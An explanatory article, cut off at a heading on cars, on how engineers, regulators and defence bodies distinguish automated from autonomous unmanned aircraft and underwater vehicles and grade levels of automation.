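# Automation, Autonomy and Levels of Autonomy in Unmanned Vehicles

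## What an unmanned vehicle has to do without a crew

An unmanned vehicle is a powered vehicle that carries out assigned tasks with no operator aboard. Unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs) fly, unmanned surface vehicles (USVs) travel on the water's surface, and autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) work below it without a tether. People use them to map the seabed, look for mines, photograph structures and carry cargo. Engineers tend to call a vehicle automated if it only follows rules fixed in advance, and autonomous if it can interpret sensor data and change its plan, though they disagree about the exact boundary. Armed forces and research agencies have also tried to grade autonomy in numbered levels. *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (US National Research Council, 2005) found that no single scale was accepted across the range of people who needed one.

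On a crewed ship or aircraft, people steer, keep track of position, watch for traffic, notice a failing pump and decide when to turn back. Without a crew, a machine on board or a person elsewhere has to do each of these jobs.

### The operator, the control station and the on-board computer

The vehicle is only one part of the system that does the job. The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007), from a working group sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts the control station as part of the unmanned system whenever the vehicle needs it to reach its goals.

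PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, divides the work in a typical way. According to PX4's *Basic Concepts*, a small on-board computer called the flight controller reads the sensors, drives the motors and keeps the aircraft stable. It can also take off, land and fly a preloaded mission. Some aircraft also carry a companion computer, usually running Linux, for heavier computing such as computer vision. The operator uses a ground control station, which is software on a laptop or tablet, to draw the mission on a map, set boundaries and watch the flight. A two-way radio connects the station to the aircraft, so the operator can change the mission during flight. If the radio link drops or the battery runs low, the flight controller triggers a failsafe, which makes the aircraft land, hold position or return to a chosen point.

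According to the National Research Council, even highly autonomous systems need humans to supply objectives and constraints and to help with launch and recovery, and often to interpret sensor data and diagnose faults. The terminology volume of NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2004) distinguishes the operator, who handles one vehicle and resolves its problems, from the supervisor, who gives mission-level directions to one or more vehicles and monitors their progress.

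### From servo to mission

Engineers arrange the work in layers. At the bottom, a servo turns a fin to a commanded angle or a motor reaches a commanded speed. Above that, the autopilot holds a heading, depth, altitude or speed. The next layer follows a route, usually a series of waypoints. Several routes and actions together make a task, such as covering one patch of seabed. The mission is the highest-level task people assign to the vehicle.

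A multicopter, a UAV that hovers on several rotors, shows how the lower layers fit together. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* describes a series of control loops in which each loop's output is the next loop's target. A position controller compares the aircraft's position with its target position and outputs a velocity. A velocity controller turns this into an acceleration, which the software converts into a thrust and a tilt. An attitude controller turns the tilt into a rate of rotation, and a rate controller turns that into commands for the motors.

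Underwater vehicles work in much the same way. *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (Durrant, Meyers and colleagues, 2025) describes an AUV with one thruster and three fins whose base design costs less than $3,000. No actuator sets its depth directly. An outer loop converts the depth error into a pitch angle, and an inner loop moves the side fins to reach that angle. The mission planner sends only a heading, a speed and a depth, so the team can replace the planner without changing the controllers.

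Higher layers can run more slowly. NIST recommends, as a nominal figure, that each layer's control cycle last ten times as long as that of the layer below. If a motor loop runs 100 times a second, the layer four levels above it makes one decision every 100 seconds. A person connected to an unmanned vehicle by a slow link can take part in decisions made every couple of minutes, but not in those made 100 times a second.

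An older vocabulary from aerospace cuts the same work three ways. Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, explain guidance, navigation and control through the example of flying an aircraft from one place to another:

- Guidance works out a path from where the vehicle is to where it should go.
- Navigation estimates the vehicle's state (position, speed, orientation) from on-board sensors and outside signals such as GPS.
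- Control applies forces through the actuators to follow the path and keep the vehicle stable.

Control therefore covers the servo and autopilot layers, guidance covers the route, and navigation provides information to both. Matni and colleagues place a slower decision layer above guidance to set the goal.

Real designs do not always keep to this ratio. In the aircraft model of *Stochastic High Fidelity Autonomous Fixed Wing Aircraft Flight Simulator* (2023), navigation runs at 100 cycles a second, and guidance and control both run at 50. Guidance can probably run that fast because the software only reads the next target from a reference trajectory that a human operator has already loaded. Planning a path around an unexpected obstacle would take much more computation.

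The autonomy literature also borrows a decision-making model from air combat, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed it in the 1970s with fighter pilots in mind. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on the blog Slightly East of New about the loop's history, Boyd was using the term by the mid-1970s, still described a straight sequence of four steps in 1989, and did not need a sketch of the loop until the early 1990s.

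A vehicle observes by collecting sensor data, orients by analysing the data and predicting what comes next, decides by selecting a course of action, and acts by carrying it out. Designers fit their software to these four steps in different ways. For its drone swarm, *Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms* (2019) assigns visual perception to observe and orient, mission planning to decide, and guidance to act. A designer who considers choosing a path a decision would assign guidance to decide instead. When a method grades a vehicle on each step of the loop, the grades therefore depend partly on which functions are assigned to which step.

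### Modes of operation

How much of this a person does at a given moment is the mode of operation. NIST defines four.

| Mode | What the person does | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Drives the actuators continuously, watching the vehicle directly, with no video or other sensor feedback | Takes no initiative |
| Teleoperation | Drives the actuators, or sets one short-range goal after another, using video or other sensor feedback | Takes limited initiative in reaching each goal |
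| Semi-autonomous | Shares the planning and conduct of the mission, with varying amounts of interaction | Shares the planning and conduct of the mission |
| Fully autonomous | Assigns the mission and does not intervene | Accomplishes the mission within a defined scope |

The third mode ranges from a vehicle that needs instructions every few seconds to one that requests human input once in a whole day. The fourth mode requires full autonomy only within a defined scope, which is easy to achieve if the scope is narrow enough. For example, a drone that loses its radio signal can climb, fly home and land without human input.

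A mode describes an arrangement between person and vehicle, and it can change during flight. When a pilot takes the sticks of a drone running PX4, the drone switches from an autonomous to a manual mode, but its sensors and software stay the same. A level of autonomy is a step on an ordered scale, and in NIST's usage the scale ranks what the vehicle is capable of. NIST's 2007 volume states that levels and modes are distinct, but some pages later it proposes the modes as a basis for defining levels of human independence, meaning how little the vehicle needs a person. Many other scales also base levels on modes, so it helps to check whether a high level on a given scale means that the vehicle is capable or only that the operator is absent.

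Most of the grading methods use the term "situation awareness", which NIST divides into three parts. Perception is detecting the elements of the surroundings, comprehension is understanding what they mean, and projection is anticipating their state in the near future. A pilot who sees a dot, recognises it as a helicopter and expects it to cross the flight path has all three. Researchers first applied the idea to human operators and later extended it to the vehicles.

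### Why water and air differ

Water blocks most of the signals aircraft depend on. Durrant and colleagues note that Wi-Fi and ordinary radio reach at most a few centimetres under water. *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN*, a 2026 paper on ocean sensor networks, puts the limit for light and lower radio frequencies at tens of metres. Acoustic modems, which use sound, have a range of up to 20 km, according to *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Vishwakarma, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026).

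Sound travels slowly underwater and carries little data. It covers about 1,500 metres a second, roughly 200,000 times slower than radio in air, according to *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026). A question sent to a vehicle 10 km away takes nearly seven seconds to arrive, and the reply takes as long again. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) lists data rates of up to 100 kilobits a second within a kilometre, about 10 between 5 and 100 km, and 1 or less beyond that. At 10 kilobits a second, a one-megabyte photograph takes more than 13 minutes to send. Field equipment can be even slower. Durrant and colleagues get 30 bytes every four seconds, or 60 bits a second, which is enough for a position, a depth and a few status flags. Their operator can follow each vehicle's status and order it to abort, but cannot steer it by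 video.

Satellite positioning fails under water too, so the vehicle must estimate its own position. It normally starts from a GPS fix at the surface, then calculates its position from its measured speed and heading, a method called dead reckoning. Small errors accumulate, so the estimate drifts further off the longer the dive lasts. Vishwakarma and colleagues describe two remedies. Acoustic beacons stop the drift, but they have a limited range and some systems need people to install them beforehand. Matching sonar readings against a stored map needs no beacons, but it works badly over a flat, featureless bottom. An AUV can also surface for a fresh GPS fix, but this takes time and energy.

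A UAV usually has satellite positioning and a radio link fast enough for live video, but it often has too little time to wait for a person. Matni and colleagues note that aircraft control must run at high frequency because the aircraft is unstable without it. At 10 metres a second, a UAV that waits one second for a person to react to an obstacle has flown 10 metres. A multicopter also falls if it loses power, whereas Durrant and colleagues made their AUV slightly buoyant so that it would float to the surface. Because an underwater vehicle lacks a fast link, it has to make even slow, high-level decisions itself, while a UAV can leave those to a person and make only the fast ones on board.

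### Two invented vehicles

Two vehicles, both invented, make it easier to compare one grading method with another.

The first is a survey AUV that maps the seabed in parallel lines for eight hours, well within the tens of hours that *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* gives for AUVs on a single charge. It has no communication link while submerged, not even the low-bandwidth acoustic link that some real AUVs keep. When its battery runs low, its software can drop or reorder lines. The real design in *Guidance of an Autonomous Underwater Vehicle in Special Situations* (2017) normally follows a fixed mission plan, but its software can also restructure the plan when energy runs short, hardware fails or the position estimate becomes too poor.

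The second is an inspection UAV, a multicopter that photographs a wind turbine for 25 minutes with a live link to its operator. It avoids obstacles by itself, but if it needs a new route, it proposes one and waits for the operator's approval.

| Layer | Survey AUV | Inspection UAV |
|---|---|---|
| Servo and autopilot | On-board software | On-board software |
| Route | On-board software follows the lines | On-board software steers round obstacles; the operator approves any new route |
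| Task | On-board software drops or reorders lines when the battery runs low | The operator |
| Mission | People, before launch | People, before launch; the operator can change it in flight |

By NIST's definitions, the submerged AUV operates in fully autonomous mode and the UAV in semi-autonomous mode, but the UAV has the harder task. The AUV runs straight lines over open seabed, and the only problem it can handle is a low battery. The UAV flies in wind, a few metres from a tower and its blades, and has to detect and avoid obstacles faster than its operator could tell it to.

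## What separates an automated vehicle from an autonomous one

The survey AUV works alone and the inspection UAV has the harder task, so either could be called the more autonomous. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two everyday senses of the word. Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, as in the French *autonome*, used of a person who can live alone. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region of a country.

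While submerged, the AUV has complete self-direction, but its self-sufficiency is enough for little beyond open seabed. The UAV has more self-sufficiency than its operator lets it use. Bradshaw and colleagues name the mistakes people make when the two properties do not match. Under-reliance is giving a machine less freedom than it can handle, as NASA did when it had a sizeable team of engineers direct its early Mars rovers in detail because a failure would have cost so much. Over-trust is leaving a machine alone in conditions that exceed its abilities. The survey AUV would be over-trusted in a harbour full of wrecks and mooring chains, where it would have as much freedom as on the open seabed but far too little ability.

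Many arguments about where automation ends and autonomy begins come down to which of these two properties should count.

### Clough's contrast and five test cases

Bruce Clough led work on measuring UAV autonomy at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in the early 2000s. *A Briefing on Metrics and Risks for Autonomous Decision-Making in Aerospace Applications*, by Frost, Goebel and Celaya, reports his distinction between automatic and autonomous systems. An automatic system, such as an autopilot, is "one that executes plans exactly as they are programmed". An autonomous system, such as one that handles an aircraft's guidance, "can decide to execute actions without outside influence".

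This contrast contains two tests. One is about the machine, which has to decide something instead of following a plan. The other is about people, who have to stay out of it. Other writers keep one test and drop the other, or add tests of their own, and between them they use at least five criteria. Five cases help to compare them:

- a washing machine that runs the programme its user picked;
- a missile with a seeker (a sensor that tracks the target), fired by a pilot at an aircraft the pilot has chosen;
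- a UAV that loses its radio link and flies home;
- the survey AUV following its fixed lines;
- the same AUV dropping and reordering lines because its battery is low.

Most engineers would probably call the first four automated and the replanning AUV at least partly autonomous. Common usage is weak evidence for a definition, but Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, make a reasonable case for respecting it. Manufactured things lack the natural boundaries that biologists look for between species, so a definition far from ordinary usage mostly adds confusion.

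The table shows which cases count as autonomous under each criterion.

| Criterion | Washing machine | Missile with seeker | UAV flying home | AUV on fixed lines | AUV replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human intervenes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chooses among actions | No | Only in steering | No | No | Yes |
| Copes with situations nobody listed | No | Arguably | No | No | Partly |
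| Sets or revises its own goals | No | No | Arguably | No | Partly |
| Learns | No | No | No | No | No |

### No human intervenes

War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* defines autonomy in its simplest form as "the ability of a machine to perform a task without human input". Its examples of autonomous, or automated, functions include anti-lock brakes and air bags.

All five cases meet the criterion, so it cannot distinguish between them. The washing machine qualifies once its user shuts the door and walks away. The AUV on fixed lines qualifies because radio does not carry through seawater, which has nothing to do with its software. The criterion measures only self-direction. A stricter version requires that nobody *can* intervene. This excludes the washing machine, which has a stop button, but still does not distinguish between the two AUVs.

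### The vehicle chooses among actions

MCDC's *Policy Guidance*, from a multinational defence project, makes a distinction similar to Clough's, stating that automatic functioning "requires fixed inputs, rules, and defined outputs". *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025) uses the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner. Any vacuum cleaner vacuums, so the autonomy of a robotic one lies in replacing a person's directions about when and where to vacuum.

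The criterion classifies the two AUVs correctly, and it excludes the UAV that flies home when the link drops, because that is its only option. But it is hard to decide what counts as a choice. A washing machine that weighs the laundry to set the water level chooses how much water to use, and the missile's seeker and autopilot determine its next turn many times a second.

*Platform Autonomy* (Besser and Göge, 2015), an article for NATO's air power centre, classifies missiles like this one as "automation rather than autonomy" because people identify the target and decide to destroy it before launch. On this view, choosing the target is the decision that matters, and steering only carries it out. The classification would not cover an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, if the missile found its own transmitter after launch, even though its steering could be much the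 same.

### The vehicle copes with situations nobody listed

Watson and Scheidt (2005), in *Autonomous Systems*, reserve the word "autonomous" for systems that "can change their behavior in response to unanticipated events during operation". Their reasoning starts with spacecraft, which their laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, builds. Spacecraft engineers have usually tried to analyse every event a mission might meet, design a response to each in advance and keep the craft simple. This gets harder as missions grow more complex. A signal from the New Horizons probe at Pluto takes up to four hours to arrive, and a standard response to a fault could be the wrong one in the middle of the flyby. Watson and Scheidt see the same problem in underwater vehicles that lose contact with the surface. The *ADEPT framework for intelligent autonomy* (2003) calls planning in advance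 for every contingency "generally a futile exercise" and concludes that vehicles need to replan on board.

Watson and Scheidt describe a three-layer software design that illustrates what the criterion requires. The lowest layer reacts within seconds. The middle layer carries out the plan and stores contingency plans that people have prepared, each paired with the event that triggers it. The top layer uses explicit models of the vehicle and its surroundings to judge whether the whole plan needs replacing and, if so, builds a new one. The UAV that flies home when it loses its link uses only the middle layer, because someone anticipated this and wrote the response.

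The replanning AUV is harder to place. Its designers foresaw the low battery but did not specify the response. If the survey has 20 lines, the vehicle could keep any of 1,048,576 different sets of lines, even ignoring their order. A planner that searches these for the best survey the remaining energy allows is doing top-layer work, whereas a rule that repeatedly deletes the last line until the energy suffices is a contingency plan. On a given day both might produce the same shortened survey, and the crew on the ship could not tell which method the vehicle had used.

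The criterion also depends on what the designers foresaw. If two teams installed identical code, the team that had foreseen more situations would have the less autonomous vehicle. The missile is also a problem for the criterion, because one fixed steering rule handles every manoeuvre its target might make, even though nobody listed those manoeuvres in advance.

### The vehicle sets or revises its own goals

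Bradshaw and colleagues report that Michael Luck and co-authors were dissatisfied with treating autonomy as a matter of degree and defined it instead by the ability to generate one's own goals. Lundgren and Wood quote a similarly demanding 2017 Ministry of Defence definition, which requires systems to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction".

None of the vehicles in the five cases invents a goal. The UAV that loses its link does replace the goal of taking photographs with that of getting home, which loosely counts as revising its goals, but this is among the simplest behaviours on the list. The replanning AUV completes part of the survey when it cannot finish the whole. Excluding the UAV requires a rule that the new goal must not be one that people stored beforehand, and almost nothing in service would then qualify. Even Clough's ideal fails, because the fully autonomous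 UAV his team describes, as quoted by Rebecca Grant in Air & Space Forces Magazine (2014), turns goals into tasks and has authority over all decisions but "receives goals from the humans". Human operators also assign the goal in the definition that Frost and colleagues take from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics.

Such a high threshold can also be politically convenient. The ministry stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and that such systems might never exist. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Lethal autonomous drones* (2019) records the accusation that the ministry was "defining away" the problems by setting the threshold so high. Armed forces do have a reason to be careful with the word "autonomous". JAPCC's *Machines Do Not Think* points out that nobody is frightened by an "autonomous" factory robot, while the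 public pictures an autonomous military aircraft as a killing machine from the *Terminator* films.

### The vehicle learns

The MCDC guidance lists learning among the kinds of processing that make autonomy possible, but learning is a poor test for distinguishing autonomous systems from automated ones. By that test, a washing machine that shortened its cycles after recording a household's habits would be autonomous, while the replanning AUV would not, because it applies the same method to each energy shortage. Watson and Scheidt list learning as a future capability and leave it out of their definition. Woudenberg (2020), in *Systems Engineering of Autonomy*, reports a Lockheed Martin team's definition that allows a system to be able to adapt but does not require it.

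Lundgren and Wood also object to including learning in use in the definition of an autonomous weapon. Armed forces have to test a weapon before they field it, and they almost certainly cannot test one that may rewrite its own program in use. Such a definition therefore decides in advance whether autonomous weapons can be lawful. The objection concerns only learning in use, so it does not apply to a vehicle whose engineers train an image recogniser ashore and then freeze it.

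Lundgren and Wood aim much of their criticism at a 2022 definition by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard. It requires an autonomous weapon to be able to change its internal states in pursuit of a goal. The weapon may also be able to change its "transition rules", which take it from one internal state to the next. Lundgren and Wood argue that deploying even a weapon with only the required ability would be illegal. Their claim seems too strong if "internal state" has its usual meaning in computing, because a washing machine changes its internal state when it moves from washing to rinsing.

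### Is there a line at all?

Defining an autonomous vehicle as one that chooses among actions comes closest to common usage, but only once the definition specifies which choices count. Three positions on the boundary between automated and autonomous vehicles handle this differently.

*Coming to Terms* (Newman, 2020), an article in the Vertical Flight Society's magazine, defines autonomy by supervision alone. For any given task, someone either supervises the machine or does not, so autonomy is binary. Supervising means watching while being able and willing to step in. A vehicle is therefore autonomous if the operator watches but cannot act, or could act but is not watching. It is not autonomous if the operator watches with a thumb on the stop button, even if they never press it. Newman writes that "the developer creates automation, and the user grants autonomy".

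The best argument for this position is that it ends the dispute over complexity. People who call a modern lift "just automation" because its job is simple have to say how hard a job must be to count as autonomous, and nobody has the authority to decide that, whereas whether someone is supervising is a matter of fact. The approach also suits missions made up of several tasks. If an operator leaves a UAV alone for a transit in good weather but supervises it in bad weather, Newman would call that a mixture of autonomous and supervised tasks, never "partial autonomy".

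The drawback is that "autonomous" no longer describes the vehicle itself. The inspection UAV becomes autonomous when its operator looks away and stops being autonomous when they look back. Newman accepts this, since for him autonomy belongs to the device in operation. But a buyer comparing the two AUVs still needs a way to describe how they differ. Newman recommends "levels of automation", with autonomy at the top, which raises the grading problem again. Supervision is also a matter of degree, since an operator who glances at the screen every ten minutes can catch a draining battery but not an approaching blade.

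Baker and colleagues take the opposite view. They describe a continuous scale from the pure automation of repetitive tasks to complete autonomy, and compare it with a newborn's growth into an adult. Further along the scale, the machine depends less on its design and on the knowledge people gave it in advance. Woudenberg's team also calls autonomy a "gradient capability".

One argument for a continuum is that engineers can turn an automated vehicle into an autonomous one by small steps. They could give the survey AUV a rule for skipping its last line, then a rule for skipping any line, then a planner that reorders lines, then a model of the currents so that the planner can predict energy use. Autonomy does not obviously begin at any one of these steps.

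A single scale from automated to autonomous would have to measure a single quantity, but there seem to be several. Woudenberg's team uses three axes: independent operation, intelligence, and collaboration with people and other machines. The team places automated functions at high independence and low intelligence, so a vehicle can move beyond automation without becoming more independent, for example by becoming more intelligent. Bradshaw and colleagues similarly object that a machine can be low in self-sufficiency but high in self-direction.

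Baker and colleagues also draw a distinction that seems to be more one of kind than of degree. Autonomy determines who does what, when and where, and control determines how. By this definition, a spacecraft's solar-array drive, which turns the panels when their current falls, is a control loop, while deciding whether charging should give way to another job would be autonomy. But they want an outer autonomy loop around every control loop in the spacecraft, from whole systems down to components, so the "what" of one layer becomes part of the "how" of the layer above.

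The third position starts from this nesting. Every vehicle runs on a program, so following a program does not make a vehicle merely automated. Baker and colleagues quote two control theorists, Antsaklis and Rahnama, as saying that every autonomous system is a control system. Wheeler, writing on the philosophy of machine autonomy, reasons that governing, for a machine, means controlling, so a self-governing machine controls itself "or some relevant aspect of" its own activity. *Autonomous Operations Basics* reproduces a compatible definition from the standards body ASTM International, in which an autonomous system directs itself towards a goal, and rules and strategies govern its behaviour. Such a system governs itself within bounds that people have programmed.

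On this view, whether a vehicle is autonomous depends on the level of description. The replanning AUV executes its code as exactly as the washing machine does, but at the level of the task it chooses which lines to survey, without a person or stored list deciding for it. The AUV on fixed lines governs only its heading and depth. Reasonable people disagree about the missile because it governs its steering but not the choice of target. The Ministry of Defence's older definition similarly held that an autonomous aircraft's overall activity is predictable, though its individual actions may not be.

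Critics can reply that everything is autonomous at a low enough level. Wheeler's example of a governing device is the Watt governor, which controls the speed of a steam engine, and Bradshaw and colleagues grant even a thermostat a degree of self-sufficiency and self-direction within its small task. A word that covers both a thermostat and a replanning AUV conveys little by itself. Writers can fix this by naming the function and its bounds each time, for example "the AUV chooses which survey lines to run, inside an area and a time limit that people set before launch". This is long-winded, but engineers can test it, unlike "the AUV is autonomous". This third position seems the most useful for describing a vehicle, while Newman's suits the question of who is answerable for a task at a given moment.

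### How aviation authorities draw the line

Regulators need one definition that works for every aircraft, and they have mostly defined autonomy by whether a human can intervene. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) defines an autonomous operation as one in which an unmanned aircraft operates "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". The UK kept the regulation when it left the EU, and the version in force in 2026 still contains this definition. *Autonomous Operations Basics* reports much the same definition from guidance by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency.

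Read literally, the regulation's definition makes a UAV that has lost its link autonomous, since its pilot can no longer intervene. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, however, an automatic return home after a lost link "does not constitute an autonomous operation", because it is a pre-programmed emergency procedure. The US Department of Defense took the same view of lost links, and Grant quotes its complaint that people in the field often use "autonomy" incorrectly for automated operations. The exclusion is sensible, but it depends on whether the aircraft is following a stored plan, whereas the regulation's definition depends on whether the pilot can intervene.

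The inspection UAV falls between the two. For the CAA, an automatic operation follows pre-programmed instructions while the pilot can still intervene. The inspection UAV's operator can intervene, so its flight is not an autonomous operation. But the UAV finds its own way around obstacles, which is more than following instructions in the ordinary sense. *UAS.SPEC.010 General provisions*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), gives examples of extra technical details that operators may add to an application, including flight modes such as manual, artificially stabilised, automatic and autonomous. An operator listing the inspection UAV's flight mode would presumably write "automatic" and add an explanation.

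ASTM defines an autonomous entity as one that can work out a new course of action without a predefined plan, using its understanding of its surroundings, and has the authority to do so. This requires both self-sufficiency and self-direction. The inspection UAV has the ability but not the authority, so it is not autonomous under this definition.

### How defence ministries draw the line

Woudenberg's team looked at ten major US government organisations, including the three main armed services, NASA and NIST, and found that their definitions of autonomy differed from one another and changed from year to year. Definitions of autonomous weapons vary less. Lundgren and Wood take the US Department of Defense's 2023 definition as standard. It describes an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition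 explicitly includes weapons whose operators can override them, which Newman would not call autonomous. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch use similar definitions. In 2026 a UN group of governmental experts agreed a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons, which must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by their operator.

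These definitions cover much old technology, including anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines. They appear to exclude the pilot's missile from the test cases, because the pilot selected the target. Their breadth makes sense if the purpose is to bring every weapon that selects its own targets under one set of rules, however crude its mechanism. The definitions do not help in judging how capable a vehicle is, since a landmine meets them but senses almost nothing and cannot move.

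In 2022, new British doctrine replaced the 2017 definition with a softer one, which is closer to the standard view but still narrower than the American definition. The doctrine repeats that the UK has no armed autonomous aircraft and does not intend to develop them.

Lundgren and Wood think the standard definition is too broad for most uses and has some odd gaps. Read strictly, it includes combat dogs and the bats that American researchers planned to fit with incendiary devices in the Second World War. It also excludes any broken weapon, because a broken weapon cannot select targets. They propose a base definition that others can add details to for their own purposes. Under it, an autonomous system is a machine-based system that, if it is working properly, can after activation identify and pursue processes that serve a goal set by a human deployer, with no human input at the time. For autonomous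 weapons, the processes are identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

The base definition does not require learning or self-made goals. Whether a machine meets it depends largely on what counts as "identifying" a process. The ordinary washing machine pursues a process that its user identified, and the UAV flying home pursues one that people stored in advance. A washing machine that measures how dirty the water is and adds a rinse has arguably identified a process for itself. The replanning AUV qualifies more clearly, as does the inspection UAV while it steers round an obstacle, although its flight is not an autonomous operation under aviation law.

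## Scales that grade how much the human does

Engineers who wanted finer grades than "automated" and "autonomous" first graded systems by how a person and a computer divide the work, probably because that is easier to observe than how well the computer understands its surroundings.

### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The most widely copied scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people control unmanned underwater vehicles that carry cameras and mechanical arms. At the time, divers were reaching their depth limits and computers were getting smaller and cheaper, but nobody could build a robot that did one-off jobs underwater unaided. The practical compromise was supervisory control, in which a computer runs the machine for short stretches while a person monitors it, takes over when necessary and changes its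 program.

In a manipulator system developed at MIT, where Sheridan worked, the operator recorded a few arm positions and commands, saved them and ran them with one button. To remove a nut, the arm gripped it, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the resisting force exceeded a set limit, the nut was still on the bolt and the arm repeated the cycle. The operator could take over at any moment by moving the control stick. A person had planned every step, but the computer determined how many turns to make.

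Sheridan and Verplank listed ten ways of dividing a job between a person and a computer. Their table filled three pages, and most later writers use a condensed version. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) takes the condensed version from guidance by the American Bureau of Shipping, which sets technical standards for ships.

| Level | Who generates the options | Who chooses | When the computer acts | Who is told |
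|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Human | Never | – |
| 2 | Computer offers a complete set | Human | Never | – |
| 3 | Computer narrows the set to a few | Human | Never | – |
| 4 | Computer suggests one | Human | Never | – |
| 5 | Computer suggests one | Human approves or refuses | After approval | Human, beforehand |
| 6 | Computer | Computer, but the human can veto | When the time for a veto runs out | Human, beforehand |
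| 7 | Computer | Computer | Immediately | Human, always, afterwards |
| 8 | Computer | Computer | Immediately | Human, on request |
| 9 | Computer | Computer | Immediately | Human, if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Computer | Computer | Immediately | Nobody; the computer ignores the human |

Suppose a vehicle has to get past a wreck. At level 2 the computer shows the operator every safe path, at level 3 it shows three, and at level 4 it recommends one. The operator still chooses the path and steers at each level, but the computer's influence grows because an operator who sees three paths will rarely consider any others.

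From level 5 up, the computer does the steering. If the operator does nothing, a level 5 vehicle waits, but a level 6 vehicle goes ahead once the time is up. A level 6 vehicle therefore responds in the same way whether the operator has agreed, left the controls or lost radio contact, unless its designers add a separate check that the operator is there.

From level 7 to level 10, the vehicle chooses and follows the path by itself, and the levels differ mainly in what information the operator receives. Engineers could probably move a vehicle from level 7 to level 8 by changing a message setting.

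The lower levels of the scale differ in the options the computer offers, the middle levels in who has authority to act, and the top levels in what the computer reports to the human. The numbers rank the levels but do not measure one quantity, so it makes little sense to say that level 8 is twice as automated as level 4. The condensed version also has no level for the nut-removing arm. At level 1 the human takes all the actions, and at every higher level the computer offers options. No level covers a person who plans the whole job and a computer that carries it out, which is how most survey AUVs work.

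### A separate grade for each stage of the work

A single level also hides which part of a job the computer does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted a way for designers to decide which functions to automate and how far. They divided work into four stages and graded each one separately, from fully manual to fully automatic:

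- Acquiring information means sensing and recording. At a low level an operator aims the sonar by hand, and at a high level the vehicle aims it and filters out irrelevant echoes.
- Analysing information means working out what the data imply, for example by predicting where a drifting vehicle will be in a minute.
- Deciding means selecting an action. The wording of the ten levels suits this stage best, since it is hard to see what vetoing a depth reading would mean.
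- Acting means carrying out the choice.

A system can be highly automated at one stage and much less so at another. A mine-hunting system might scan the seabed and classify echoes without human help, leave the decision about each object to an officer, and then automatically send a vehicle to the chosen object. Rating that system with a single number would obscure either the automatic classification or the human decision.

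Parasuraman and colleagues expected designers to choose the grades by first considering their effects on people, then the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action. They stressed that automation changes people's work rather than simply removing it. An operator who no longer steers has to monitor instead, and people can lose track of a situation they only watch.

Bureau Veritas, another company that sets standards for ships, uses the four stages in a scale of its own, which the National Academies reproduce.

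| Degree | Acquiring | Analysing | Deciding | Starting the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0, human operated | System | Human | Human | Human |
| A1, human directed | System | System | Human | Human |
| A2, human delegated | System | System | Human | System |
| A3, human supervised | System | System | System | System |
| A4, full automation | System | System | System | System |

A3 and A4 have the same entries and differ only in reporting. At A3 the system always tells the human what it decides and does, and at A4 it does so only in an emergency. At A0, the lowest degree, the system already gathers the information, so a ship with radar has one automated stage even if its crew does everything else.

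### Endsley and Kaber's variant

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, also worked with four functions, asking who monitors the situation, who generates options, who selects one and who implements it. But they turned these functions back into one list of ten levels.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
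|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
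| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Batch processing is the level that was missing for the nut-removing arm. But the two ten-level scales do not match number for number. At Endsley and Kaber's level 7 the human has to choose from the computer's options, whereas at Sheridan and Verplank's level 7 the computer chooses, acts and reports afterwards. "Level 7" is therefore ambiguous unless the scale is named.

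The researchers tested their levels on thirty people in a computer simulation and made the automation fail several times. In normal conditions, people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions. When the automation failed, people recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Performance was also worse when human and computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Higher levels therefore did not reliably improve performance, and some of the shared arrangements in the middle were among the least effective. Because the task was simulated, the sizes of these effects may not carry over to people supervising real vehicles, although similar trouble after failures is plausible in any job where someone has to take over suddenly.

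### Cars: driving task, design domain and fallback

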